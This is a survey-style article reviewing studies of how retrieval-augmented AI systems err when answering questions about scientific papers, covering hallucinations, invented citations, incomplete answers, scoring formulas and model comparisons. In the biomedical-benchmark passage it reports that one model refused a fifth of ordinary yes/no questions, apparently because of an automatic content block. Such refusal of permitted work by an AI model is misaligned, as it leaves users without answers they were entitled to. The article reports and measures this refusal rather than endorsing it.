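Do Rosario and colleagues measured this directly in August 2026 using "knowledge-gap canaries", questions whose answers were missing from the collection. They took 1,000 short questions about general facts, collected one web page for each and loaded all the pages into three commercial RAG products. A check showed that 18 of the pages did not contain the answer they were meant to supply. These gaps were unplanned, but the researchers kept them as a test. They put every question to each product three times, which gave 54 trials per product with an absent answer. Any answer in these trials counted as a violation, even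 a correct one.

They also scored every response with a formula that penalises errors:

$$Q=P(\text{correct})-k\,P(\text{wrong})$$

An abstention scores 0. If a system has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score for answering is $p-k(1-p)$, which is at least 0 only if $p\ge k/(k+1)$. With the study's main penalty, $k=4$, a system should answer only if it is at least 80% likely to be right. With $k=9$, the threshold is 90%.

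| Product and model | Accuracy | Precision | Answered when the answer was absent | $Q$, $k=1$ | $Q$, $k=4$ | $Q$, $k=9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 3 Flash | 96.8% | 97.0% | 53 of 54 | 0.916 | 0.793 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.4 | 94.8% | 98.0% | 12 of 54 | 0.925 | 0.862 | 0.757 |
| CustomGPT.ai, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.6% | 97.5% | 9 of 54 | 0.840 | 0.767 | 0.645 |

Google's product had the highest accuracy because it almost never declined to answer. The penalty moved it to second place, and at $k=9$ to last. The drop to last place depends on the rule for absent answers, which counted 33 of its correct answers as violations. Without the rule, it would score about 0.70 at $k=9$ and stay ahead of CustomGPT.ai, at about 0.67. OpenAI's lead over Google at $k=4$ narrowly missed statistical significance, and the difference between Google and CustomGPT.ai could easily be due to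 chance.

The products differed much more clearly in abstention. Google's answered 98% of the absent-answer trials, OpenAI's 22% and CustomGPT.ai's 17%. The last two figures are too close to rank on 18 questions. Do Rosario's group works for CustomGPT.ai, but the instructions did not favour its product, because only the other two were explicitly told to decline if the documents lacked an answer.

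The study says that the answers were absent from the whole collection, but it reports only that each question's own page lacked the answer. If a page collected for another question contained it, some answers counted as violations were actually supported. The questions also concern general facts, and the study did not test the products on obscure papers, where a model's memory is less often right.

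### Finding errors in answers about research papers

*Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)* (Sinha, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset for testing hallucination detectors on scientific answers. It has 900 questions about award-winning papers on language technology, 100 in each of nine languages, and more than 7,000 answers from 16 openly available models. The person who wrote each question also marked its answers for factual errors and fluency. An answer counts as a hallucination if it is fluent but false.

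The models received a paper's title, its authors and sometimes its abstract, but never its full text. CAP therefore mostly records what models invent from memory, and its error rates do not apply to RAG systems.

The researchers scored detectors by macro-F1. Precision ($P$) is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall ($R$) is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags. F1 combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for finding wrong answers and the F1 for finding right ones. Nearly nine in ten English answers in the test set were wrong, so a detector that flagged every English answer would have an F1 of 0.93 for wrong answers but 0 for right ones, and a macro-F1 of 0.47.

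Six ready-made detectors did little better than that, scoring between 0.43 and 0.50 in English and between 0.29 and 0.46 over all languages. One likely reason is that the researchers cut each paper into passages, ran the detector on each passage and kept the highest probability of an error. A correct answer needs support from only one passage, and the others may well look like mismatches. If a detector wrongly flagged a correct answer on 5% of passages, independently each time, it would flag that answer at least once in a 40-passage paper 87% of the time. Giving the detectors only the relevant section raised HDM-2's English score by 0.12 but slightly lowered FAVA's.

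Better detectors soon followed. *SHROOM-CAP* (Sinha, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on the same data in which a team using GPT-5 mini with retrieval scored 0.92 in English. The best scores were 0.76–0.87 in French, Hindi, Italian and Spanish, and 0.64–0.72 in Bengali, Gujarati, Malayalam and Telugu. The English answers came from two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-3-8B, which were not given the papers, so many of their errors may have been easy to find.

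Errors in answers from a RAG system may be closer to the source and harder to detect. Li and colleagues used 4,592 claims from answers by Scopus AI, Elsevier's retrieval-based research assistant. The best detector in their competition had an average F1 of 0.62 across the three labels. The choice of test claims also made the task harder, because an expert and a model had disagreed on all of them. The labels cannot be used to estimate how often Scopus AI makes mistakes, because the researchers had a language model insert errors into 65% of the claims before the experts saw them, to obtain enough examples of each type of error.

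## What errors do scientists find in answers about their own papers?

Scientists can check answers about their own papers more thoroughly than outside judges can, because they notice missing results as well as wrong ones. Martin-Boyle and colleagues relied on this advantage in their NASA study, in which scientists asked a RAG system questions about their own papers and then assessed its answers.

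In the first phase, two experts on the research team wrote 68 questions, 57 about single papers and 11 that drew on several. One expert worked on noise from moving air, and the other on inspecting materials without damaging them. They commented on every answer to their questions, and a specialist in language technology helped them label the errors. The experts and the specialist shared 20 labels, but 15 came only from the experts and 14 only from the specialist. In an answer about testing a microphone array, for example, only the expert noticed a problem with the sequence of tests. The whole team then sorted the labels into seven categories: incorrect answers, hallucinations, incomplete answers, misread questions, failures to combine information, formatting problems and system failures.

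In the second phase, ten more scientists with 10 to 45 years of research experience each chose three of their own papers and wrote 12 questions, three about each paper and three about all three together. In two-hour sessions, they read the answers for the first time and thought aloud. They commented freely at first, then went through a checklist based on the categories.

The system ran on the older model Mixtral-8x7B and could not read figures, so its failures do not show how often current systems fail, though the study's error categories are less dated. The study also gives no error rate for its system. Such a rate would be hard to apply to students anyway, because the experts were invited to ask probing questions and one deliberately wrote misleading ones.

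### What went wrong in the answers

Many incorrect answers got the general idea right but made mistakes in the details. One put the largest difference between a simulation and an experiment at 16%, while the differences in the source ranged from 1% to 14%. Another explained a method broadly correctly but wrote $p_x$ where the paper has $p_a(x,t)$. A student who copied that equation would miss that the quantity changes over time.

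Martin-Boyle and colleagues use "hallucination" in its general sense, and they found it in definitions, numbers and references. One scientist asked about "BVI noise". BVI stands for blade–vortex interaction, which occurs when a helicopter blade meets the swirling air left by another blade. The system expanded it as "Boundary Value Problem", which does not match the initials. It then discussed the monopole terms of the noise calculation, although BVI noise belongs to the dipole terms. The explanation was internally consistent and could have convinced a beginner.

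Other answers referred to page 13 of a ten-page article and to table 19 of a paper with four tables. One reference named one author correctly but got the remaining author details wrong. Errors about the subject itself are harder to catch than these, which anyone can find by opening the PDF. Asked "What is a diffractive optic?", the system listed reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion as the processes involved but left out diffraction, which gives the device its name.

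Incomplete answers could omit a paper's main point. One question was about the main limitations of a method for modelling satellite visibility in cities when there are many satellites. The author wanted to read that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of satellites. If each satellite is either visible or blocked, 10 satellites give $2^{10}=1{,}024$ combinations and 20 give more than a million. The answer mentioned that computing all the combinations might become demanding, but not that their number grows exponentially. The study classifies this as a missed main point, though another reader might have called it a missing detail.

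Smaller omissions could do as much harm. One answer correctly listed the four measurements that engineers had made on a set of microphones but left out the test conditions, such as the frequency and sound pressure used for calibration. The experts considered the description misleading without these conditions because the measured performance depends on them.

Some answers were accurate but did not address the question. One scientist asked how diffractive optics are made, and the system described their properties and uses. "None of it's wrong," the scientist commented. "But it's not the question that was asked." A checker that compares each claim with the source could give such an answer a perfect score for faithfulness. In another case, an author asked how the team had reconciled real-world and simulated data to allow a fair comparison. The author wanted to know how the team had converted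 the two kinds of data into a common form, but the system described how the team had made the simulation more realistic.

Missing background knowledge also caused misreadings. A scientist asked about the benefits of a safety system in "nominal operation", meaning normal conditions, although the system engages only in a crash. The model did not detect that a crash rules out normal conditions.

The experts also complained about formatting, especially wordiness. Some wanted full technical detail, while others criticised the same amount of detail as verbose. One answer referred to points A and B without defining them.

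The last category, system failures, includes false statements that information is missing. One expert asked for experimental results, and the system replied that the paper did not provide specific numbers. The numbers were in a table on page 8, which showed that centralised designs reduced sound power more than decentralised ones. Tables are easily lost when a paper's text is extracted and split into passages, but the system made the same mistake with prose. It stated that a paper did not specify the architecture of a microphone array, although the paper's whole purpose was to explain that architecture.

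The study does not establish which step caused these failures. Martin-Boyle and colleagues label them retrieval failures, but also suggest that the system found relevant text and did not identify it as answering the question, which would be a failure of the language model. Their table for the second phase records no retrieval failures, although their discussion attributes the missing page-8 results to one.

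Most of the experts preferred that the system admit ignorance rather than give an unreliable answer. One praised it for declining to estimate numbers from a figure it could not read. But its reply about the missing results was also an admission of ignorance, and it was false. A student who has not read page 8 cannot tell that reply from a justified one.

### Correctness and completeness vary separately

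The experts judged separately whether an answer was right and whether it was complete, which gives four combinations. The examples below answer the student's question about whether spaced practice helps and whether the benefit lasts.

| | Complete | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | "Scores were 6 points higher after a week, with no difference after a month." | "Scores were 6 points higher after a week." |
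| **Incorrect** | "Scores were 16 points higher after a week, with no difference after a month." | "Scores were 16 points higher after a week." |

Martin-Boyle and colleagues kept the combinations apart because they need different remedies. Checking numbers, equations and citations against the source can expose the false 16. The answer in the top right leaves out the result after a month, which no check of its stated claims can reveal. A follow-up question might elicit that result, but only if the student suspects something is missing. One expert was especially worried about this kind of error, because only someone who has read the paper closely would know the system had ignored a section.

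### What the experts noticed with and without a checklist

Before they saw the checklist, all ten scientists in the second phase found both incorrect and incomplete answers. Only one noticed false citation details. The table shows how many scientists reported certain types of error at each stage.

| Error | Free comments | With the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreted the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Wrong details | 8 | 2 |
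| Missed the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Misunderstood the question | 8 | 1 |
| Answered a different question | 1 | 2 |
| Ignored a whole paper | 1 | 2 |
| Invented page, section, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
| False citation details | 1 | 8 |

The second column seems to count only experts who had not already reported the error, because the drop from ten to zero in the first row would otherwise make little sense. If so, nine of the ten experts eventually found false citation details. However, the study's text mentions only five who found them with the checklist, which would make six in total. The study does not explain the difference, but even five is a large increase from one.

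The checklist mainly helped experts find errors in citation details. No other specific error was reported by more than three additional experts. The checklist asked whether each citation's author names, year, title, venue and other details were correct, which few experts had checked unasked. One had noticed a mistake only because it was in their own name. The experts had already compared numbers, figures and arguments with their papers before they saw the checklist. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the experts did not know that language models often invent references, and that looking up bibliographic details took too much time in a short session.

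The experts always used the checklist on their second reading of the answers, so rereading alone may have helped them find more errors. A stronger test would have given half of them a second free reading instead. Rereading alone probably does not explain the result for citations, since an expert can reread a wrong publication date many times without looking it up. But it could easily explain the whole increase for errors that only one or two more experts found with the checklist. The checklist was also tiring. It had 34 questions according to the text, though the printed version has 31.

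The second phase was also meant to test the categories, and all seven appeared again in the experts' free comments. This support is weaker because the same team analysed the comments and, according to its description of the method, used its existing labels where they fitted. The team also found errors that had no label yet, including invented equations and false technical properties, so the list was still growing. All the experts worked in science or engineering, and a historian or a literary scholar might find other kinds of errors.

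Researchers also skip checks in their ordinary work. For *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 11 doctoral students and five postdoctoral researchers use chatbots of their choice, mostly ChatGPT with GPT-4o, for tasks they had already planned. The four who summarised papers checked selected points when they knew the paper, often because something conflicted with what they remembered. They tended to accept summaries of unfamiliar papers unchecked, although they were less able to spot errors in those.

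References that looked academic reassured some participants and made others suspicious. Several postponed checking until they needed the information for their own writing. One found a quotation in the source and then accepted the next two without checking them. Checking could also be awkward, as when a participant searched a paper for "mind perception theory", got no results, and found the passage only after removing the word "theory".

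Pointing out errors does not necessarily lead people to correct them. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, tested an interface that splits an answer into claims and matches them with claims from the papers. It marks claims without support and shows relevant claims that the answer left out. In the study, 26 NASA researchers each edited two drafts of about 300 words on Mars exploration, written by Google's Gemini. They used the new interface for one draft and ordinary links to source sentences for the other. Average trust in the language model was 3.68 out of 7 with the new interface and 4.22 with the links. Yet the participants kept about as much of the drafts in both cases, according to this measure:

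$$\text{reliance}=1-\frac{\text{words added, deleted or replaced}}{\text{words in the longer version}}$$

The formula ignores common words such as "the" but counts negations. Reliance averaged 0.75 with the new interface and 0.73 with the links, a difference well within chance. The researchers interpret this as a gap between trust and behaviour, and suspect that limited time and a cluttered screen discouraged editing. But the formula measures how much text people changed, not whether they fixed errors. Someone who corrected three false numbers in a draft with 150 counted words would score 0.98, almost the same as someone who changed nothing. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the warnings helped participants remove errors.

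### Errors by type of question

Martin-Boyle and colleagues sorted all 188 questions from both phases into 11 types and counted each kind of error within each type. The table shows the most notable results for six of them. Each percentage is a share of the errors recorded for that type of question.

| Type of question | Questions | Share of recorded errors |
|---|---|---|
| Critical evaluation of the research | 29 | 50% incorrect or incomplete, 15% hallucinations |
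| Comparing or improving methods | 28 | 59% incorrect or incomplete |
| How a study was carried out | 9 | 44% incomplete, 33% failures to combine information |
| Confirming a fact | 9 | 14% hallucinations |
| Future directions | 8 | 25% system failures |
| Calculations and derivations | 5 | 30% system failures |

These shares do not show which types of question are riskiest. Suppose a system made two errors on 20 questions of one type, one of them a hallucination, and 20 errors on 20 questions of another type, ten of them hallucinations. Hallucinations would make up 50% of the errors for both types, although the system hallucinated ten times as often on the second.

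The researchers conclude that RAG systems perform worst when a question requires interpretation or criticism, because four such types of question had the most errors: comparing methods, critical evaluation, practical applications, and the wider context of the research. Together these types account for 106 of the 188 questions, so they would probably have had the most errors even if every question were equally difficult. The experts asked 24 questions about applications and 24 about technical details, and those about applications produced more errors, which slightly supports the conclusion.

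Some of the percentages may come from very few cases. For example, the 44% and 33% for how a study was carried out would match four and three errors out of nine. The pattern is still plausible, because the steps of a procedure are often scattered across a paper, and a system that retrieves separate sentences can easily miss a step.

### Combining several papers

Questions about several papers produced errors that cannot occur with a single paper. An answer about four papers described "a central theme in all three papers" and then used content that appeared only in the fourth. Another matched the publication years of three papers with the wrong content. Some answers credited one paper's techniques to the experiments in another. A student who relied on such an answer could attribute a real finding to the wrong paper.

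Eight of the ten scientists noticed without the checklist that answers were disjointed. Many of these answers described each paper in turn without comparing them. The system's design probably contributed, because its first search divided its 12 sentences evenly among the papers. With three papers, each supplied only four sentences, and even after the later searches the model never received a whole paper. Some experts also asked questions that required knowledge from outside the papers. The model often answered these from memory despite its instructions, and the answers became more general. When one expert asked whether methods from some of the papers could solve problems in the others, the system answered that they "could potentially be applied". The expert thought it should have admitted that it did not know.

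Earlier work on news articles and conversations had also found vague answers. In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) examined more than 700 points that language models had drawn from sets of documents. Most errors occurred because the models ignored instructions or made points too general to be useful.

Poor retrieval explains part of the problem. Some questions in *PaperMind* (2026), a test based on scientific papers, require a model to find other sources and combine them with the paper. Models often stopped searching too early, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score rose by 22.6% when the researchers supplied the sources directly. In other failures, the model did not notice a false assumption in a question from a peer reviewer who had misunderstood something.

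A model can also answer wrongly when the correct name or claim is somewhere in the retrieved text. It may choose another, answer vaguely or merge several into one. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) calls this "composition failure" and attributes most of the failures it analysed to it. The definition probably makes that share too high, since a passage can contain the right name without the facts needed to recognise it as the answer.

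More recent models still have difficulty combining papers, even when they don't have to retrieve them. In *SciDocBench*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models all the papers that each question required. On questions that involved integrating notation, datasets or results across papers, Qwen3.8-Max had the best score in September 2026, at 63.0 out of 100, and Claude Opus 5 scored 62.8. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest score on finding and verifying evidence, at 78.2, but scored only 54.6 on combining papers. The researchers had removed every question that four strong models all answered perfectly, so these scores understate how well the models would do on everyday questions.

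Claude Opus 5, which had the highest overall score, also made errors that fit the NASA categories. When asked for the metrics in one section of a paper, it gave all four but added two from outside that section. When it checked a table where the researchers had inserted errors, it found two of the errors but missed an incorrect average.

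## How much do errors depend on the language model?

The NASA scientists tested only one language model, Mixtral-8x7B, so their study cannot show which errors a better model would have avoided. Other researchers have given several models the same papers and questions. The fairest comparisons also keep the rest of the system the same, because a different retriever or prompt can change the answers.

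### Five early models and 21 questions

Dayarathne and colleagues ran an early comparison of this kind, now mainly of historical interest. They had GPT-3.5 and the four small open models answer questions using the same computer science abstracts, all published in 2023 and 2024. They also asked ChatGPT the same questions. It then ran on GPT-3.5 and had no access to the abstracts.

A model had to answer 21 questions with "yes", "no" or "do not know". The paper reports only accuracy and precision, but these are enough to calculate how many answers were right, wrong or "do not know". ChatGPT's accuracy was 47.6%, which is 10 right answers out of 21. Its precision was 62.5%, so it answered "yes" or "no" to 16 questions, got 6 of those wrong, and answered "do not know" to the other 5.

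| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | 95% interval for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 with retrieval | 19 | 2 | 0 | 71–97% |
| Mistral-7B with retrieval | 18 | 3 | 0 | 65–95% |
| Orca Mini with retrieval | 17 | 4 | 0 | 60–92% |
| LLaMA 2 with retrieval | 13 | 6 | 2 | 41–79% |
| Falcon with retrieval | 13 | 6 | 2 | 41–79% |
| ChatGPT without retrieval | 10 | 6 | 5 | 28–68% |

The last column is not in the paper. It gives the range of true accuracies that fit each result reasonably well, calculated with Wilson's formula:

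$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of correct answers, $n$ is the number of questions, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For GPT-3.5, with $\hat p=19/21$, the interval is 0.84 ± 0.13.

GPT-3.5 answered one more question correctly than Mistral, but their intervals overlap almost completely, so the test does not show which was better. Reliably detecting a real difference of that size would take several hundred questions. The benefit of retrieval is much clearer, since GPT-3.5 with retrieval got 19 answers right and ChatGPT without it got 10. But the test favoured retrieval, because ChatGPT's training data ended in January 2022, before any of the papers appeared.

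With the abstracts, LLaMA 2 and Falcon each answered 13 of 21 questions correctly and gave as many wrong answers as ChatGPT did without the abstracts. Tossing a coin would give 10 or 11 right answers on average, so 13 is not clearly better than guessing.

Some of the differences between models may come from the prompts. When Dayarathne's group asked Mistral about a particular edge computing design without using the model's own prompt format, it replied that the text did not mention the design. It found and described the study when the group used that format.

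The remaining questions needed long answers about quantum computing. An expert in the field and Google's Gemini each rated the answers poor, average or excellent. Of the 100 ratings for models with retrieval, 42 of the expert's were "poor", compared with 21 of Gemini's. The expert rated one of ChatGPT's answers excellent, and Gemini rated eight excellent. The expert could read the relevant abstract, while Gemini compared each answer only with a reference answer, which may explain part of the gap. Gemini's ratings also sometimes changed when the researchers repeated a question or changed the instructions slightly. Even so, Dayarathne and colleagues describe the two sets of ratings as nearly in agreement.

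The paper concludes that GPT-3.5 gave the best long answers, but the expert evaluator slightly preferred Mistral, rating 10 of Mistral's answers excellent and 5 poor, compared with 9 excellent and 8 poor for GPT-3.5. The paper's text gives an average similarity to the reference answers of 0.4479 for GPT-3.5 and 0.2754 for Mistral, but its table gives 0.2291 and 0.2339, which puts Mistral ahead. The text also mentions nine long answers per model, while the table has 20 ratings for each model with retrieval, and the expert's ratings of ChatGPT add up to only 17. The long-answer results are therefore too unreliable to rank the models.

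### Questions chosen because models fail them

*ELAIPBENCH* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used far more questions, with 403 multiple-choice items about 137 AI papers. The 14 models tested received the full text of each paper, so the main scores did not depend on retrieval. Most questions have two or three correct options out of four, and an answer counts as correct only if it includes all of them and no others.

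The researchers kept a question only if GPT-4o mini and two other small models all got it wrong. On the first attempt, 67% of the questions failed this filter. The scores are therefore much lower than they would be on ordinary questions.

A person who had published AI papers then tried to answer each remaining question. Questions they answered correctly within 20 minutes counted as "easy", those they answered correctly but more slowly as "moderate", and those they got wrong as "hard".

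| Model | All 403 questions | 194 easy or moderate | 209 hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.0% | 82% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 | 38.7% | 79% | 1.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 38.5% | 79% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 37.5% | 77% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.5% | 74% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 19.4% | 40% | 0.5% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 9.7% | 20% | 0% |
| Person | 48.1% | 100% | 0% |

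Dai and colleagues conclude that models perform far below human experts. But the human score of 48.1% is just the share of questions classed as easy or moderate, because a question was classed as "hard" if the expert got it wrong. Another expert might have failed different questions.

The results on hard questions are stranger, because no model averaged more than two right answers out of 209, while random guessing should give at least 21. A guess would be right 25% of the time on questions with one correct option out of four, and 10% of the time on questions with two or three, since there are ten ways to choose two or three options from four. Well-designed wrong options could account for some of this. Mistakes in the answer key could too, because the person and the models would usually all be marked wrong on a question with a wrong key, which would put it among the hard ones. A second person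 checked each question against the evidence, which should have removed some of these mistakes.

Five of the seven models in the table scored within five points of each other, even though Qwen3-8B is much smaller than GPT-5. Asking the models to reason step by step made a bigger difference. GPT-4o's score fell from 37.5% to 25.3% and DeepSeek-V3's from 40.0% to 29.8%. Dai's group found that in over half of 30 sampled wrong answers, the model had reached the right answer and then rejected it. One question asked which settings in a paper were hyperparameters, meaning values that researchers choose instead of having the model learn them. QwQ-32B correctly included a threshold, then dropped it because the paper's researchers had fixed it at 10% without trying other values.

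The test settings may also have lowered the scores of models that reason at length. The researchers limited each response to 4,096 tokens, including the reasoning. QwQ-32B, which wrote the longest reasoning, scored below the roughly 13% expected from guessing on the whole set, so it may often have reached the limit before answering.

The subject of the papers can matter more than the choice of model. *RAG-Driven Scholarly Assistant* (Waseek, Karim and colleagues, 2026) compared four small open models using an automatic score for factual consistency. Mistral-7B scored 0.66 on computer science papers and 0.79 on mathematics papers. Within any one subject, the four models' scores differed by at most 0.06. These scores are weak evidence because the abstract mentions five papers and the main text mentions fifty.

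### Newer models with a single paper

Newer models rarely get simple facts wrong when they have the paper. *ResearchQA* (Imran and Solanky, 2026) tested eight models inside one tool for asking questions about a paper. Each model answered the same 100 questions and had to support its claims with exact quotations. A Gemini model scored factual accuracy and completeness from 1 to 5, and a program checked whether the quotations appeared in the paper. The table shows six of the models. GLM-4.7 and gpt-oss-120b are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them.

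| Model | Factual accuracy | Completeness | Quotations found in the paper | Required sections cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.00 | 4.94 | 82% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.98 | 4.98 | 81% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.97 | 4.87 | 83% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.91 | 4.73 | 79% | 76% |
| GLM-4.7 | 4.91 | 4.88 | 84% | 78% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.75 | 4.57 | 70% | 64% |

The factual scores are almost perfect, but the test was lenient. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the questions and expected answers, no expert validated them, and a model from the same family gave Gemini 3.1 Pro its perfect score of 5.00.

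The models differ more clearly on the program's checks. For questions that require evidence from several parts of a paper, the models cited between 54% and 96% of the required sections. A model that doesn't cite the section with the one-month result may well leave that result out of its answer. GLM-4.7 matched the best closed models on quotations but cited fewer of the required sections.

Imran and Solanky count every quotation that the program could not find as fabricated, which probably overstates the number of fabrications. The program ignores differences in spacing and hyphenation, but it rejects a quotation if the model changed a single word or if text extraction damaged the passage.

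Their test of false premises has a similar weakness, because a model that accepts the false premise still passes if all its quotations are real. A model also passes if it declines to answer. The test used 23 of the 100 questions, which ask, for example, about the placebo group in a study without one. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 20 of these questions, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 17 and gpt-oss-120b passed 11. An earlier version of the test accepted only quotations from a prepared list, and changing this rule raised the scores by about 65 percentage points although the models' answers did not change. The results show how often models gave quotations the program could not find, but little about how often they noticed the false premise.

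Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, ran a test closer to the yes/no questions that Dayarathne's group used, but with 1,000 questions. The models had to answer each question "yes", "no" or "maybe" from a biomedical abstract. The researchers scored the answers against a fixed key, with no model as judge.

| Model | Right | Refused | Accuracy on answered questions (95% interval) |
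|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 650 | 200 | 81.3% (78.4–83.8%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 766 | 0 | 76.6% (73.9–79.1%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 752 | 0 | 75.2% (72.4–77.8%) |
| GPT-5 | 717 | 0 | 71.7% (68.8–74.4%) |

Claude Fable 5 was the most accurate when it answered, but it gave the fewest right answers because it refused 200 questions, a fifth of the total. It would have needed to get 116 of those (58%) right to match Opus 4.6 overall. The refusals appear to come from an automatic block on some biomedical content, not from missing evidence in the abstracts, so a student who gets one can't conclude that the paper lacks the answer.

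GPT-3.5's score of 19 out of 21 does not show that it is better than these models, because the questions are different, the newer test offers a third option, and the older result rests on very few questions.

Retrieval can also affect an older and a newer model differently. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) describes a tool that supplies life-science literature to models. With this literature, GPT-4o was more precise but answered fewer questions, while GPT-5.4 answered more questions at about the same precision. The GPT-5.4 result was clearest on questions about biological sequences, where the share of questions answered rose from 85% to 98.8% and accuracy rose from 52.5% to 63.8%.

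Figures remain difficult, although many newer models can read them, unlike the NASA system. For *LABBench2* (2026), Laurent, Bou and colleagues had biologists write questions that can be answered only from a particular figure or table. According to Edison Scientific's *LABBench2* leaderboard, the best score with the full PDF was 64% for figures, by GPT-5.2, and 88% for tables, by Claude Opus 4.6. With only an image of the figure or table, the best scores were 66% for figures and 95% for tables. Most of the errors on figures therefore came from reading the figure rather than finding it in the paper. The leaderboard does not include any newer models.

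### Newer models with a hundred papers

*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) tested three current products on a much larger task, giving them 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. Schultz had already led a published review of the same articles, so the researchers could compare the products' work with an existing database.

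Two of the products, Codex and Claude Code, are agents that can open and search files on the user's computer. The third is Google's NotebookLM. Each product filled in one row per article, with details of how the article used the term and a supporting quotation.

| Result | Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) | NotebookLM (Gemini 3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations that were word for word | 100 of 100 | 101 of 101 | 94 of 101 |
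| Exact quotations with the right page | 100 of 100 | 98 of 101 | 42 of 94 |
| Passing mentions classed as substantial | 66 of 84 | 34 of 84 | 65 of 84 |
| Prefrontal troughs correctly recorded | 1 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Prefrontal troughs wrongly recorded | 0 | 10 | 33 |

Codex and Claude Code never altered a quotation, a much better result than in Imran and Solanky's test. The newer models may partly explain the difference, but the agents could also copy text directly from the files, and the researchers checked quotations against three different extractions of each PDF. NotebookLM altered the wording of seven quotations without marking the changes.

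The products misinterpreted passages that they had quoted accurately. All three recognised the 18 articles that discuss the Spanish plume in depth, but they also classified many passing mentions as substantial discussions. A student who relied on these classifications would greatly overestimate how much research exists on the topic.

Codex and NotebookLM made opposite kinds of error on prefrontal troughs, which are areas of low pressure ahead of a cold front. Codex missed six of the seven articles that describe one, while NotebookLM found six of the seven but reported 33 more that the database does not have. Some of the 33 may be defensible, because the researchers counted every departure from their own database as an error.

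The products then wrote reviews of the articles, and two experts rated the reviews from 1 to 5 without knowing which product had written each one. One expert clearly preferred Claude Code's review, giving it an average of 4.32, compared with 3.68 for NotebookLM's and 3.34 for Codex's. The other expert's averages were all between 2.78 and 2.92, with Codex's the highest. Both experts rated every review higher for accuracy than for insight.

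Al Kalbani and colleagues found no invented references in the reviews, an improvement on the false citations in the NASA study. Their test was easier, though, because the products cited the supplied articles by identification number. NotebookLM still attributed a sentence to an article that does not contain it. The sentence came from a referee's comment on the manuscript.

All three reviews overstated how far the articles agree, although the instructions prohibited claiming consensus without evidence. NotebookLM's review claimed "absolute consensus". One review also described the plume as warm and moist, although the original definition is warm, dry air above a moist layer. Several of the supplied articles contain the same mistake.

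These differences may not come from the language models alone, because each product also searches and reads files in its own way. A fairer test would run GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.5 inside the same system.

### Models that have not been tested

No published test appears to measure how often GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon makes errors when answering questions from supplied papers. *When Figures Disagree with Text* (2026), which studies whether models notice conflicts between a paper's figures and its text, used both to grade or audit the work of older models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Fable 5's results on abstracts do not show how well it handles full papers, where the answer may depend on a table or on a condition stated several pages away.

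None of these comparisons both gives old and new models the same retrieved passages and has experts check every claim in the answers. Without such a test, nobody can calculate how much of the improvement since GPT-3.5 comes from better language models and how much from longer context windows, better text extraction or easier questions.

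## How much do errors depend on how passages are retrieved?

Several research groups have kept the language model fixed and changed only how the system selects the text the model reads. They compared keyword retrieval, dense retrieval, hybrids of the two, retrieval from a graph of concepts, and giving the model whole papers without retrieval.

### How each method selects text

BM25, the standard keyword method, scores a passage $p$ on each word $t$ of the question $q$ and adds up the scores:

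$$\text{BM25}(q,p)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{IDF}(t)\,\frac{f\,(k_1+1)}{f+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|p|}{L}\right)}$$

IDF is a weight that is larger for rarer words, $f$ is the number of times the word appears in the passage, $|p|$ is the length of the passage and $L$ is the average passage length. Developers choose $k_1$ and $b$, often setting them to 1.5 and 0.75. With these values, in a passage of average length, one mention multiplies the word's weight by 1, two mentions by 1.43 and ten by 2.17, so each further mention adds less. BM25 suits questions that contain an exact term, such as a gene name or a chemical formula, but it does not count synonyms as matches.

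Dense retrieval, which compares embeddings, suits questions in a student's own words. But passages about two related compounds can have very similar embeddings, so the system can retrieve passages about one when the question concerns only the other.

A hybrid runs both searches and merges the results. Mala, Gezici and Giannotti, in *Disentangling Faithfulness Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tried several ways of merging and got the best results from a weighted average. They rescaled each method's scores to run from 0 to 1 and then combined them:

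$$\text{score}=0.7\,s_{\text{keyword}}+0.3\,s_{\text{dense}}$$

A passage that scores 0.4 on keywords and 1.0 on embeddings gets a combined score of 0.58, just ahead of a passage with 0.7 and 0.2, which gets 0.55. A reranker, a model that processes the question and a passage together, can then reorder the best candidates. It can estimate relevance more precisely than a comparison of two separate embeddings, but it is too slow to run on every passage in a large collection.

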